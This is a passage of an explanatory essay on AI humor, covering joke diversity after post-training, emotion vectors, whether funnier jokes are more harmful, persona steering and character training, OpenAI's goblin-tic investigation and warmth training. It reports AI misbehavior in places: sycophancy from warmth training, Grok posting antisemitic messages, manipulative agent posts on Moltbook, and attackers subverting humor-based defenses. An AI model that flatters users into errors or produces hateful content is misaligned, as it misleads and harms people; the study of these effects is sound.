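Variety rises sharply and quality mostly holds, with Llama the clear exception. But asking for five jokes at once produces most of the gain. People who compared jokes by another model, Qwen3, saw the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated the jokes 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for five at a time and 3.01 for five with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later tested questions with many valid answers, though not jokes, and found that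 verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers.

These results suggest that post-training changes which joke a model tells first more than which jokes it can tell. That is easy to fix for someone who wants a list of ideas, but it is a bigger problem for an assistant that makes one passing remark, since its user hears only the first joke. The assistant could write five jokes and pick one, but it would need good taste in jokes, and model judges have not been shown to share people's taste.

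Heavy post-training doesn't always produce this much repetition. OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, were already two or three times as varied as Claude 4 Sonnet when asked for single jokes. It isn't clear why. Switching off Olmo 3's written reasoning did not restore variety overall, though it made stories slightly more varied, so written reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

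Models still repeat themselves, though. *Persona Generators* (2026) mapped jokes written with standard prompts and found clusters about skeletons, about atoms and about snails walking into car dealerships. It also used automated search to improve a program that writes personas. Jokes from the resulting personas, which were more varied, clustered less.

Safety has little to do with why models favor the fork-in-the-road pun, since many other puns about cars are just as safe. Training for approval may be partly responsible, along with the narrow range of examples that many models imitate.

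### Lowering the emotional pitch

A model might also joke less because post-training has given it a more subdued persona. Developers want this to some extent; OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, faults the reply about lattes and comfortable socks for not being subtle. Researchers have also started to look for such changes inside models.

In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted what they call emotion vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An emotion vector is a direction in this space of numbers that goes with one emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the procedure on Google's open Gemma 2 models. It has four steps:

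1. Claude writes short stories that each depict one emotion. Hollowell used 205,200 of them, 12 for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics.
2. The model under study reads the stories, and the researcher averages its activations over each one, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
3. The average for all the stories about one emotion, minus the average for all the stories, gives that emotion's vector.
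4. To compare a model before and after post-training, the researcher gives both versions the same new texts and measures how closely their activations point along each vector. The difference between the two readings is the emotion's shift.

The Anthropic researchers took Claude's readings just before its reply began, on a mix of neutral and challenging prompts. According to Hollowell, "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" rose the most after post-training, and "spiteful" fell the most. On neutral prompts, the readings before and after post-training still had a correlation of 0.83, so the change was only partial.

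This is weak evidence that Claude became less funny, though it fits the idea of a more somber assistant. The published shifts average over all the prompts, including the challenging ones, so a model that has learned to take a painful message seriously could score higher on "gloomy" without being any less playful about a filename. Gloom and humor can also go together, as in deadpan comedy. Most importantly, the readings describe what the model represents internally, and Hollowell cautions that finding such vectors doesn't show how a model uses them when it writes. To connect the shifts to humor, researchers would have to change those representations and see whether the jokes change.

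The pattern also doesn't seem to be general. Hollowell compared Claude's shifts with those of three sizes of Gemma 2 and found hardly any relation, with correlations of −0.24 for the smallest model, 0.23 for the middle one and 0.03 for the largest. "Spiteful" was among the emotions that rose most in the smallest Gemma. In the largest, the ten that fell most included "reflective", "nostalgic", "guilty" and "sorry", and the ten that rose most included "resigned", "docile" and "indifferent", but also "nervous" and "mad". None of the largest model's twenty is a word for amusement. Hollowell took readings from neutral dialogues and averaged them over most of each text, so some of the difference from Claude may come from the method.

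Models' written output also shows that post-training doesn't always calm them. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from three families. Because base models aren't trained to chat, both versions were given the opening of an assistant's reply to continue. Some openings stopped after 20 tokens, and others stopped where the first emotional language appeared. Post-training amplified distress in Gemma. Post-training can evidently produce a more agitated persona as well as a flatter one, but neither result is strong evidence about humor.

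### Are base models funnier?

If post-training removes humor, a base model should be funnier than the assistant made from it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) offers some support for this idea. Its "aligned" models, which had been through post-training, did worse than base models at tasks that call for unpredictable output. They picked 7 too often when asked for random numbers, and they favored pleasantness over originality in creative writing. Models that scored better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

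But unpredictable writing isn't necessarily good writing. No one seems to have published a comparison of base and post-trained models on jokes, so stories are the closest substitute. Karouzos and colleagues had each version of Olmo 3 write 16 stories for every prompt. By one measure, the base model's 16 stories contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the post-trained versions. The post-trained models used a much wider vocabulary, so they were writing much the same stories in different words. Yet a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

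That margin probably overstates the improvement. A base model has not learned to follow requests, so it can lose by failing to write a proper story. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was also post-trained and may favor conventional writing too. Still, given this result, it is hard to argue that variety alone would make a model funny. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards unrelated to creative writing. These versions kept nearly all the variety in their stories and won only about half of their comparisons with the base model.

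Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine the two qualities in one score. For a pair of stories, with each quantity between 0 and 1, it is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

One way to score a pair of stories is to multiply their two quality ratings together, then multiply by one minus their similarity. Suppose a base model's stories each have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2. A pair scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.128. If a post-trained model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6, a pair scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.256. The post-trained model scores twice as high, even though its stories are half as different from each other. On this kind of measure, models trained on preferences beat base models in both creative writing and programming. The formula favors them somewhat,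 because it counts quality twice and variety once. For jokes, the right balance between quality and variety depends on the listener. Only quality matters to someone who hears a single joke, but someone who talks to the assistant every day will notice repeated jokes.

Ajayi and Mitra argue in *HumorGen* that predicting the next word already conflicts with the surprise that comedy needs. If so, part of the problem is present in base models, before any post-training. A good predictor should be able to learn that a joke is likely to end unexpectedly, but finding a good surprise is harder.

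Some kinds of post-training seem to make models funnier, at least according to model judges. The small HumorGen model, which was trained on jokes, outperformed larger models with general-purpose post-training. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra associate better humor with skill in comic techniques, such as incongruity and escalation, rather than with model size alone. The ranking includes no base models, so it can't show how ordinary post-training affects humor. But the content of post-training seems to matter a great deal, and most developers use material other than jokes.

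None of these comparisons isolates safety training. A base model and a finished assistant differ in everything the assistant learned in post-training, from following instructions to laying out an answer. Comparing one training stage with the next is more precise, but each stage usually trains helpfulness, accuracy and safety together. *HumorReject* comes closer because it changes how one model refuses, but its test used harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how funny the model is when answering other requests.

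A clean test would train two copies of one base model on the same examples, but leave out the safety examples for one copy. People would then compare the copies' jokes on harmless subjects without knowing which copy wrote them. Olmo 3's training data are public, so a university group could probably run this experiment, though nobody seems to have done so yet.

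## Are the funnier jokes also the more harmful ones?

We have reason to expect safety training to interfere with humor only if harmful jokes are often the funny ones. Under benign violation theory, a joke needs something wrong in it, which makes this plausible. But the theory doesn't imply that more harm makes a joke funnier, and one of the experiments behind it suggests the opposite.

McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, gave 36 students a story about a man who behaves indecently with his kitten. In the version where the kitten purrs, 61 percent of readers said they were amused, compared with 28 percent in the version where it whines. Nearly everyone was disgusted either way, so the harm made the story less funny. Another story, about a church that raffles off an SUV, amused 92 percent of students who never went to church and 62 percent of those who did, although both groups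 were about equally disgusted.

A violation can also be too mild to be funny. *You Must Be Joking!*, a discussion of the theory, gives the example of a toe stubbed five years ago, which is too trivial to joke about, and a car accident yesterday, which is too serious. Jokes should therefore get funnier as the violation gets worse, up to a point that differs between listeners, and then get less funny. If that is right, training a model to avoid whatever might offend anyone would remove many jokes that most people consider harmless. Training it to avoid only what most people find cruel should remove much less humor.

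### What the ratings reward

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, tested whether models' harmful jokes get higher humor ratings. They used six open models: three sizes of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 8B and two Mistral models. They took 10,000 setups from a Reddit joke forum, all harmless in themselves but with original punchlines that relied on stereotypes. Each model then wrote five punchlines for every setup.

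Two programs rated the jokes. Dogra and colleagues trained one to predict a joke's upvotes on the forum, and used it to pick the best of every five punchlines. The other, a general language model, labeled jokes "Not Funny", "Amusing" or "Hilarious". A language model also labeled the jokes for stereotypes and toxicity, meaning hateful or abusive content.

| Type of joke | Average upvote-based score | Share labeled "Hilarious" |
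|---|---|---|
| Not stereotypical | 0.834 | 69% |
| Subtly stereotypical | 0.869 | 68% |
| Strongly stereotypical | 0.891 | 81% |
| Not toxic | 0.844 | 62% |
| Mildly toxic | 0.863 | 91% |
| Severely toxic | 0.900 | 83% |

The most harmful jokes have an upvote-based score about 7 percent higher than the cleanest, for both stereotypes and toxicity. The 10 to 21 percent in the paper's abstract matches the largest gains for single models. The "Hilarious" labels peak at mild toxicity and then decline, as benign violation theory would predict, but the upvote-based score keeps rising. The humor labels correlate weakly with the harm labels, at 0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity.

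Even a weak correlation matters if a developer selects strongly for humor. Suppose humor and toxicity both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.21, and the most toxic 10 percent of jokes are unacceptable. The funniest of five random jokes is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for humor, so its expected toxicity is 0.21 × 1.16, or about 0.24 standard deviations, above the mean. Its chance of being unacceptable is about 15 percent. For the funniest of 50, the chance is about 20 percent. Reinforcement learning on a humor score would also push toward more toxic jokes.

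Dogra and colleagues go further and suggest that stereotypes cause the higher scores. They base this on the models having written several punchlines for each setup. But the averages in the table's score column include only one punchline per setup, so the stereotyped and clean jokes come from different setups. Some setups may lend themselves to both stereotypes and good punchlines.

The ratings also come almost entirely from models. Dogra and colleagues report that the upvote predictor's scores correlated at about 0.5 with real upvotes, which reflect the taste of one forum. The harm labels are uncertain too, since a specialized classifier labeled 71 percent of the ordinary jokes toxic, while the language model labeled 35 percent that way.

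People rated only a separate, much smaller set of satirical headlines, written by ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model. The percentages that Dogra and colleagues give for each model are consistent with a total of 275 headlines. Stereotypes appeared in 25 of the 117 headlines that people found funny (21 percent) and in 21 of the 158 that they did not (13 percent). A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 13, so it is suggestive at best. The toxicity figures for this set mean little, because the detector classified about 82 percent of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

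Not all stereotypes went with higher scores, either. Dogra and colleagues broke down the upvote-based scores for one OLMo model by subject. Jokes with gender stereotypes averaged 0.780, but jokes with religious stereotypes averaged 0.747, practically the same as jokes that mentioned such groups without stereotyping them (0.746). Jokes with racial stereotypes scored lowest, at 0.612, below jokes unrelated to any of these groups (0.669).

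### Jokes among AI agents

Humor and harm also occur together in posts that weren't written for an experiment. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents may post, launched in January 2026, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Cui and colleagues analyzed more than 30,000 entries from before February 1, 2026. Other researchers had already labeled each entry by topic and on a five-level toxicity scale, and Cui and colleagues labeled whether each was humorous. Unsafe content was more common among the humorous entries, especially content labeled "Edgy" or "Manipulative". On several topics, including politics and identity, more than half of the unsafe entries were humorous.

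This correlation could arise without humor making anything less safe. People set up these agents and can tell them how to behave. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the agents as writing agreeable text by default, unless something like a strong system prompt pushes them another way. An owner who asks for a provocative agent will probably get both more jokes and more unsafe posts. One agent quoted in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) wrote that many others "want to stand out, provoke, or sell". Provocation may well attract engagement on Moltbook, since Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that adversarial posts got six times as much engagement as normal ones.

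Harmful intent could also lead to humor, if agents that set out to manipulate others add jokes to make their messages more welcome. The labels overlap too, because a dark joke is a good reason to call a post "edgy." To isolate the effect of humor, researchers could have agents with identical instructions write each post twice, once with jokes and once without.

### Harm that models miss

A developer who wants to keep only the harmless jokes needs a way to recognize the harmful ones, some of which contain no offensive word. One example in *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) compares a wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The paper's dataset contains 3,000 written jokes, about 6,000 images and 1,200 videos, which seven volunteers sorted into safe, explicitly harmful and implicitly harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful jokes that each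 of two models recognized as harmful.

| Material | GPT-5.2, implicit | GPT-5.2, explicit | Gemini 3 Pro, implicit | Gemini 3 Pro, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 88 | 90 | 65 | 57 |
| Arabic text | 72 | 86 | 48 | 69 |
| English images | 50 | 89 | 11 | 61 |
| Arabic images | 42 | 47 | 23 | 44 |

GPT-5.2 detects implicit harm nearly as well as explicit harm in English text, the form most jokes in an English chat take. It does much worse with images and somewhat worse in Arabic. However, a high detection rate doesn't prove understanding. ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model, caught 92 percent of the implicitly harmful Arabic texts, but its overall accuracy of 56 percent implies that it also flagged about three quarters of the safe ones. Training a model against such a detector would remove most of the model's humor.

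Some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what counts as harm. Under the annotation guideline, a joke is harmful if it has sexual, violent, religious or similar themes "capable of causing discomfort". A pun about a student who takes Viagra because a professor advised studying hard is labeled explicitly harmful. Many adults would call it just silly, but a model that labels it safe is marked wrong.

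### Who the joke is on

Much of the harm in these studies depends on the joke having a target, meaning a person or group it makes fun of. Models don't treat all targets alike. For *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) audited 600 AI-generated images from 150 prompts and had ChatGPT revise images to make them "funnier". Stereotyped portrayals of age, body weight and visual impairment became more prominent in the funnier images, while racial and gender minorities appeared less often, according to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*.

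Some of these groups appeared less often, which we wouldn't expect if stereotypes were simply what makes a picture funny. Developers may have trained their models more carefully on race and gender than on weight or eyesight. That would explain the difference, but the audit can't confirm it. The result isn't reassuring even for the groups that appeared less often, since leaving people out of pictures is also a form of bias.

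Whether a model refuses a joke also depends on who is telling it. Kim, Son and colleagues sent five models the same requests with the joke's teller and target swapped (*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, 2026). Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by wealthy people about poor people 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse, and GPT-4o had a 44-point gap for jokes by White people about Black people. Grok 4 had small gaps in most categories but a 25-point gap for race.

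One argument for this asymmetry is that mocking people who have less power can add to harm they already suffer. Kim and colleagues object that the models judge identities rather than requests. Many of the requests they tested were explicitly for an attack or an insulting stereotype, so a model that refused in both directions would have had no gap.

### Jokes without a victim

A joke doesn't need a human target. Puns break rules of communication and absurd remarks break rules of logic, according to *Offensive or amusing?*, a study of teasing between brands. Both can therefore supply the violation that the theory requires without hurting anyone. *Play-mirth theory* likewise finds no evidence that all humor involves aggression.

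Psychologists often divide humor into four styles, and only one, aggressive humor, is directed against other people. Affiliative humor is meant to bring people together, self-enhancing humor helps someone stay cheerful in difficulty, and self-defeating humor makes fun of the speaker. An assistant that sees a file named "final-FINAL-v7" could make itself the target by saying that it has read millions of documents and still can't tell which one is final.

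Humor can even help a model decline harmful requests. *HumorReject* trained two small models on only 400 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. For 200 harmful requests, the preferred reply was a harmless joke and the rejected reply was a harmful answer. For 200 ordinary requests, a normal answer was preferred to a joke, so that the models would also learn when not to be funny. In one example, a user wants a podcast that spreads false information about a deadly disease, and the preferred reply proposes an episode about people who break into a chicken dance whenever they hear the word "broccoli".

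On 100 harmful requests, training raised the share of the Llama model's replies that were jokes from 0 to 95 percent and cut outright refusals from 96 to 2 percent. The model answered about 95 percent of a set of harmless requests both before and after training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the replies to harmful requests were humorous, but not how funny they were. A joke could also be a poor answer to someone in real distress, and Cui and colleagues have since shown that attackers can subvert humor-based defenses. Still, the model joked more without becoming less safe on direct requests, which suggests that jokes don't have to be harmful.

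### How much of the trade-off is inherent?

Some of the funnier jokes probably are more harmful. A roast has to mock someone, dark comedy needs a grim subject, and the comedians who ran into refusals wanted this kind of material. People who enjoy such jokes will find a model less funny if it won't write them.

Training data seems to explain more of what Dogra and colleagues observed. They measured how predictable each punchline was to the model that wrote it, using the average of −log *P* over its tokens, where *P* is the probability the model gives each token. A lower average means a more predictable punchline. In the OLMo models, the average fell from 2.83 for punchlines without stereotypes to 2.76 for strongly stereotyped ones, so the stereotyped punchlines were more predictable to these models. In the other three models, it rose from 2.65 to 2.75. Dogra and colleagues add that stereotypes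 may be predictable in any kind of text, not only in jokes.

Asking for inoffensive jokes cut the share of stereotyped jokes from 61 to 52 percent for one OLMo model and from 61 to 44 percent for a Mistral model, but toxicity fell by only one or two points. Dogra and colleagues conclude that the harm is partly built into what the models have learned about humor. However, every setup came from a joke with a stereotyped punchline, which makes inoffensive endings harder to find than they would be in ordinary conversation.

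Newer models do better on other material. Cui and colleagues had five of them, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, continue humorous texts. Of the results, 3 to 10 percent were toxic and 3 to 7 percent contained stereotypes. Model judges, whose labels human experts reviewed, rated about 97 percent or more as at least amusing, but no more than 5 percent as hilarious. The models and prompts differ from those of Dogra and colleagues, so we can't credit the drop in harm to better training alone. But a model can evidently be mildly funny nearly all the time with little toxicity, and an assistant's passing remarks seldom need to be funnier than that.

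Developers can change the raters more easily than any other part. A humor score based on one forum's upvotes will reward whatever that forum likes, including its prejudices. Dogra and colleagues recommend scoring humor and harm separately and training on both. That would let a developer penalize a cruel joke without penalizing a pun, if the harm score distinguishes between them.

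## Can developers add playfulness without changing anything else?

Even with a reliable way to score humor, a developer still has to add humor to an assistant that already works. The developer can write a system prompt, let users choose a personality, adjust the model's internal activations as it answers, or train the model to have a new character. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks prompts, adjusted activations and training in order of increasing effort and effect. Each method can also change things the developer meant to leave alone, and the usual tests often fail to detect those changes.

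### Prompts and selectable personalities

A system prompt, like the one that turns Claude into the sarcastic Hal, takes the least work to add and is the easiest to undo. A personality that users pick from a menu can be just a prompt, though the developer may also train the model to follow it well.

Lambert says that prompting works surprisingly well but isn't stable. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested this on three small open models with prompts for 11 personas, one of them humorous. When they added an instruction like "stop role-playing and respond naturally", the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. That is partly an advantage, since a user who wants a straight answer can get one by asking.

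A prompt can change more than the tone, though. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI said the underlying model had not changed. It blamed an update that was live for about 16 hours and included instructions to be blunt even if that offended politically correct people, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

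The episode shows that a few lines asking for irreverence can override much of an assistant's training. It is weak evidence about humor, because none of the instructions xAI blamed asked for jokes, and an assistant that copies the tone of hateful posts would be dangerous even if it were completely serious.

### Steering toward "humorous"

Developers can also steer the model, which means changing its activations instead of its prompt. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to find the direction in the activations that goes with a character trait, which they called a persona vector. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six traits, including "humorous". The model answers 20 questions under each of five pairs of system prompts, where one prompt asks for the trait and the other for a neutral manner. Like an emotion vector, the humor vector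 *v* is a difference between average activations, in this case the average under the humorous prompts minus the average under the neutral ones. When the model later answers a user, the researchers replace each activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v*. A larger α should make the answer more humorous.

A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. As Izawa and colleagues increased α, the answers eventually stopped making sense, and this happened sooner when they steered toward a trait than away from it. Yet the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, changed by no more than half a percent for any trait except a tendency to hallucinate. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that steering had changed only the models' manner.

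Izawa and colleagues suspected that the usual method adds the vector at a point that also carries the network's information about everything else, so they looked for the specific parts that produce the trait. In each of their two main models, they found three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, that strongly influenced all six traits. Steering only those heads worked much better. In Qwen 2.5 7B, they could reach an average humor score of 60.7 while keeping coherence at 80 or above, compared with 17.8 using the usual method. When they switched off the most influential heads in a model with a persona prompt, the persona faded but coherence and MMLU held steady.

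This is the best evidence that a developer can change a model's manner separately from its knowledge. But it comes from small models, and Izawa and colleagues found such heads spread over several layers in two larger ones. A model also assigned the humor score, so the score shows that the answers contained more joking but not whether people would find them funny.

*Persona Matters* (2026) describes an experiment that steered models toward seven traits while they wrote short answers to school questions, which GPT-5.2 then graded. For Qwen3-4B, steering toward "humorous" lowered the average grade by 0.42 points, the largest drop of the seven traits. In general, steering lowered grades most for literary analysis and hardly changed them for factual science questions.

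But steering the same model toward "serious" and "factual" also lowered its grades, so much of the damage may come from steering itself. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant effects. This seems to be the closest existing test of how added humor affects answer quality, and it doesn't involve training.

### Training a humorous character

Character training is the most thorough method, but companies publish little about how they do it. Maiya and colleagues built an open version and released the code, data and trained models. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which had already had ordinary post-training. Training the humorous persona takes three stages.

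**Writing a constitution.** The researchers write about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", as long as the teasing is respectful. Under other statements, the assistant should consider people's feelings when it uses humor, joke about its own imperfections, and bring some levity even to serious or complex subjects. Microsoft's guidance would forbid that levity where the stakes are high. For each statement, the researchers write five possible user messages, and a larger model writes 45 more. This gives about 500 messages per persona. The researchers then add a public set of general requests.

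During distillation, a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher and answers every message with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, such as Llama, answers the same messages without the constitution. The researchers then train the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own.

They do this with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. It gives each reply *A* an implied score

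*s*(*A*) = β log(*p*_new(*A*) / *p*_old(*A*))

where *p*_old is the student's probability of writing the reply before training and *p*_new is its probability now. Training puts the scores of the two replies into the formula that links reward scores to raters' choices, and adjusts the student until the teacher's reply is the likely winner. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. For the teacher's reply to lead by one point, it must become e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier relative to the student's reply. If that gain falls entirely on a teacher's reply of 200 tokens, each token becomes only about 5 percent likelier on average.

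**Introspection.** The student now writes its own training material. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten requests to reflect on itself, such as a request to write a Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers train it on these 12,000 texts, which should fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

One example shows the effect of each stage. When Maiya and colleagues asked the original Llama for a haiku, it wrote about snow and moonlight, and it tended to return to such subjects when they asked again. It still wrote about snowflakes and winter after distillation, but after introspection it compared its thoughts to popcorn, "some sweet and some sour". The last haiku is livelier, but the user hadn't asked for a funny one, so the training changed the content as well as the tone.

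The second stage makes such side effects likely because it pushes the student slightly toward every token in the teacher's reply, including those that have nothing to do with humor. The student may also pick up the teacher's most common words, usual reply length and factual mistakes. Maiya and colleagues saw this with a deliberately malicious persona, whose teacher gave subtly wrong answers. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 53.9.

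Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability with well-meaning personas. They tested only two of those, though: "flourishing", a candid persona devoted to human welfare, and "loving", a gentle and supportive one. They didn't run these tests on the humorous persona. The scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, are also less reassuring than their summary:

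| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 |

Qwen's scores fell by around 7 points, which is too much to put down to chance with standard errors of about 1.2 points. Gemma's scores rose slightly. Even a kind persona can apparently make some models less truthful, though not all.

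The trained characters were hard to remove. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary answer, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. A separate program then predicted the persona from the continuation. Its accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama after all three stages and 0.79 after distillation alone. When instructed to drop their characters, trained models also kept them more reliably than prompted or steered models did.

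Maiya and colleagues count this as a success, but one of their instructions reads "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A user might well write that to an assistant that won't stop joking. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override style, so it is a fault if a humorous character persists after this request.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how far a trained style can spread. It explains why the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

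OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 percent more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

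The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. The creatures were concentrated in replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the replies gives

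Nerdy replies: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other replies: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

and 26.7 / 0.342 is about 78. The average Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average reply elsewhere. The prompt may not explain all of that, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games.

OpenAI suspected its training as well. It used Codex, its coding agent, to examine replies the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained the creature words with those that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it scored the replies with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The company doesn't report how many datasets it checked or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favoring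 creatures, and 21 coin flips would produce 16 or more heads only about one time in 75.

The advantage didn't need to be large. Reinforcement learning penalizes the model for straying from its earlier version, and β is the weight of that penalty. If a goblin raises a reply's score by only β, the odds of writing one in the ideal result of training rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. That happens to be close to the 2.75-fold increase OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1.

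OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. A very low rate is still low after it doubles, but nearly all of ChatGPT's replies were written without the prompt, so even a small increase there could add many mentions.

The reward favored a playful style, and some of the playful replies mentioned creatures, so the model wrote about creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's replies as examples for later training, which probably made the habit stronger. In the examples for GPT-5.5, the company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

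OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the model's prompt in Codex, and published a command for users who wanted to keep the goblin references.

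The account is convincing, though it comes from an investigation after the fact. OpenAI didn't train a second copy of the model without the reward, which would have shown how many of the mentions of goblins the reward caused. GPT-5.5 is the strongest evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, since its mentions of goblins can't have come from a Nerdy prompt.

Maiya and colleagues also train each model on its own writing, so their method could strengthen a tic in the same way. And a reward for playfulness could spread worse habits than the goblins. In emergent misalignment, for instance, training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behavior.

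### What warmth training can and can't tell us

Accuracy matters more than vocabulary, and the best study of how a change of manner affects it is about warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked each the same questions before and after training.

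| Questions about | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned being sad. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals. Agreeing with users even when they are wrong is called sycophancy.

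To test whether further training alone caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also raised error rates, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

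As with steering, standard tests mostly didn't detect the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, but Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to talk into producing harmful material.

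Training for humor may not cause errors the way training for warmth did, because warmth is only an analogy for humor. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting instructions. These call for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but don't mention jokes. The most likely explanation for the errors is that people who want to seem warm avoid contradicting each other, and models learn this connection from human writing.

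Humor often works against sycophancy. Maiya and colleagues asked their sarcastic Llama about the claim that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. It mocked the user's internet research and pointed out that doctors generally get paid whether or not people get vaccinated. The reply was rude but not sycophantic. A humorous model might instead make different errors, such as exaggerating or dropping a dull but important warning to make room for a joke.

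The warmth result still matters in practice because developers rarely ask for humor alone. Maiya and colleagues describe their humorous persona as a warm assistant, and OpenAI asks for playfulness under the heading "Be warm". A model trained on such descriptions may learn to avoid disagreement as well as to joke.

But this isn't inevitable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open models with more and less agreeable personas. Agreeable personas made some models much more sycophantic, but in others the relationship was absent or reversed. The paper recommends explicitly telling agreeable personas to put accuracy first.

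### What the usual scores miss

Researchers mostly use other models to evaluate personas. A judge model may score a trait directly, as GPT-4.1 mini did for humor. Maiya and colleagues also used a less direct method, in which they gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the reply showed. They used 25,000 such choices to calculate chess-style ratings for about 150 traits, before and after training. These ratings can reveal unintended changes, but only in traits on the list, which doesn't include habits such as mentioning goblins.

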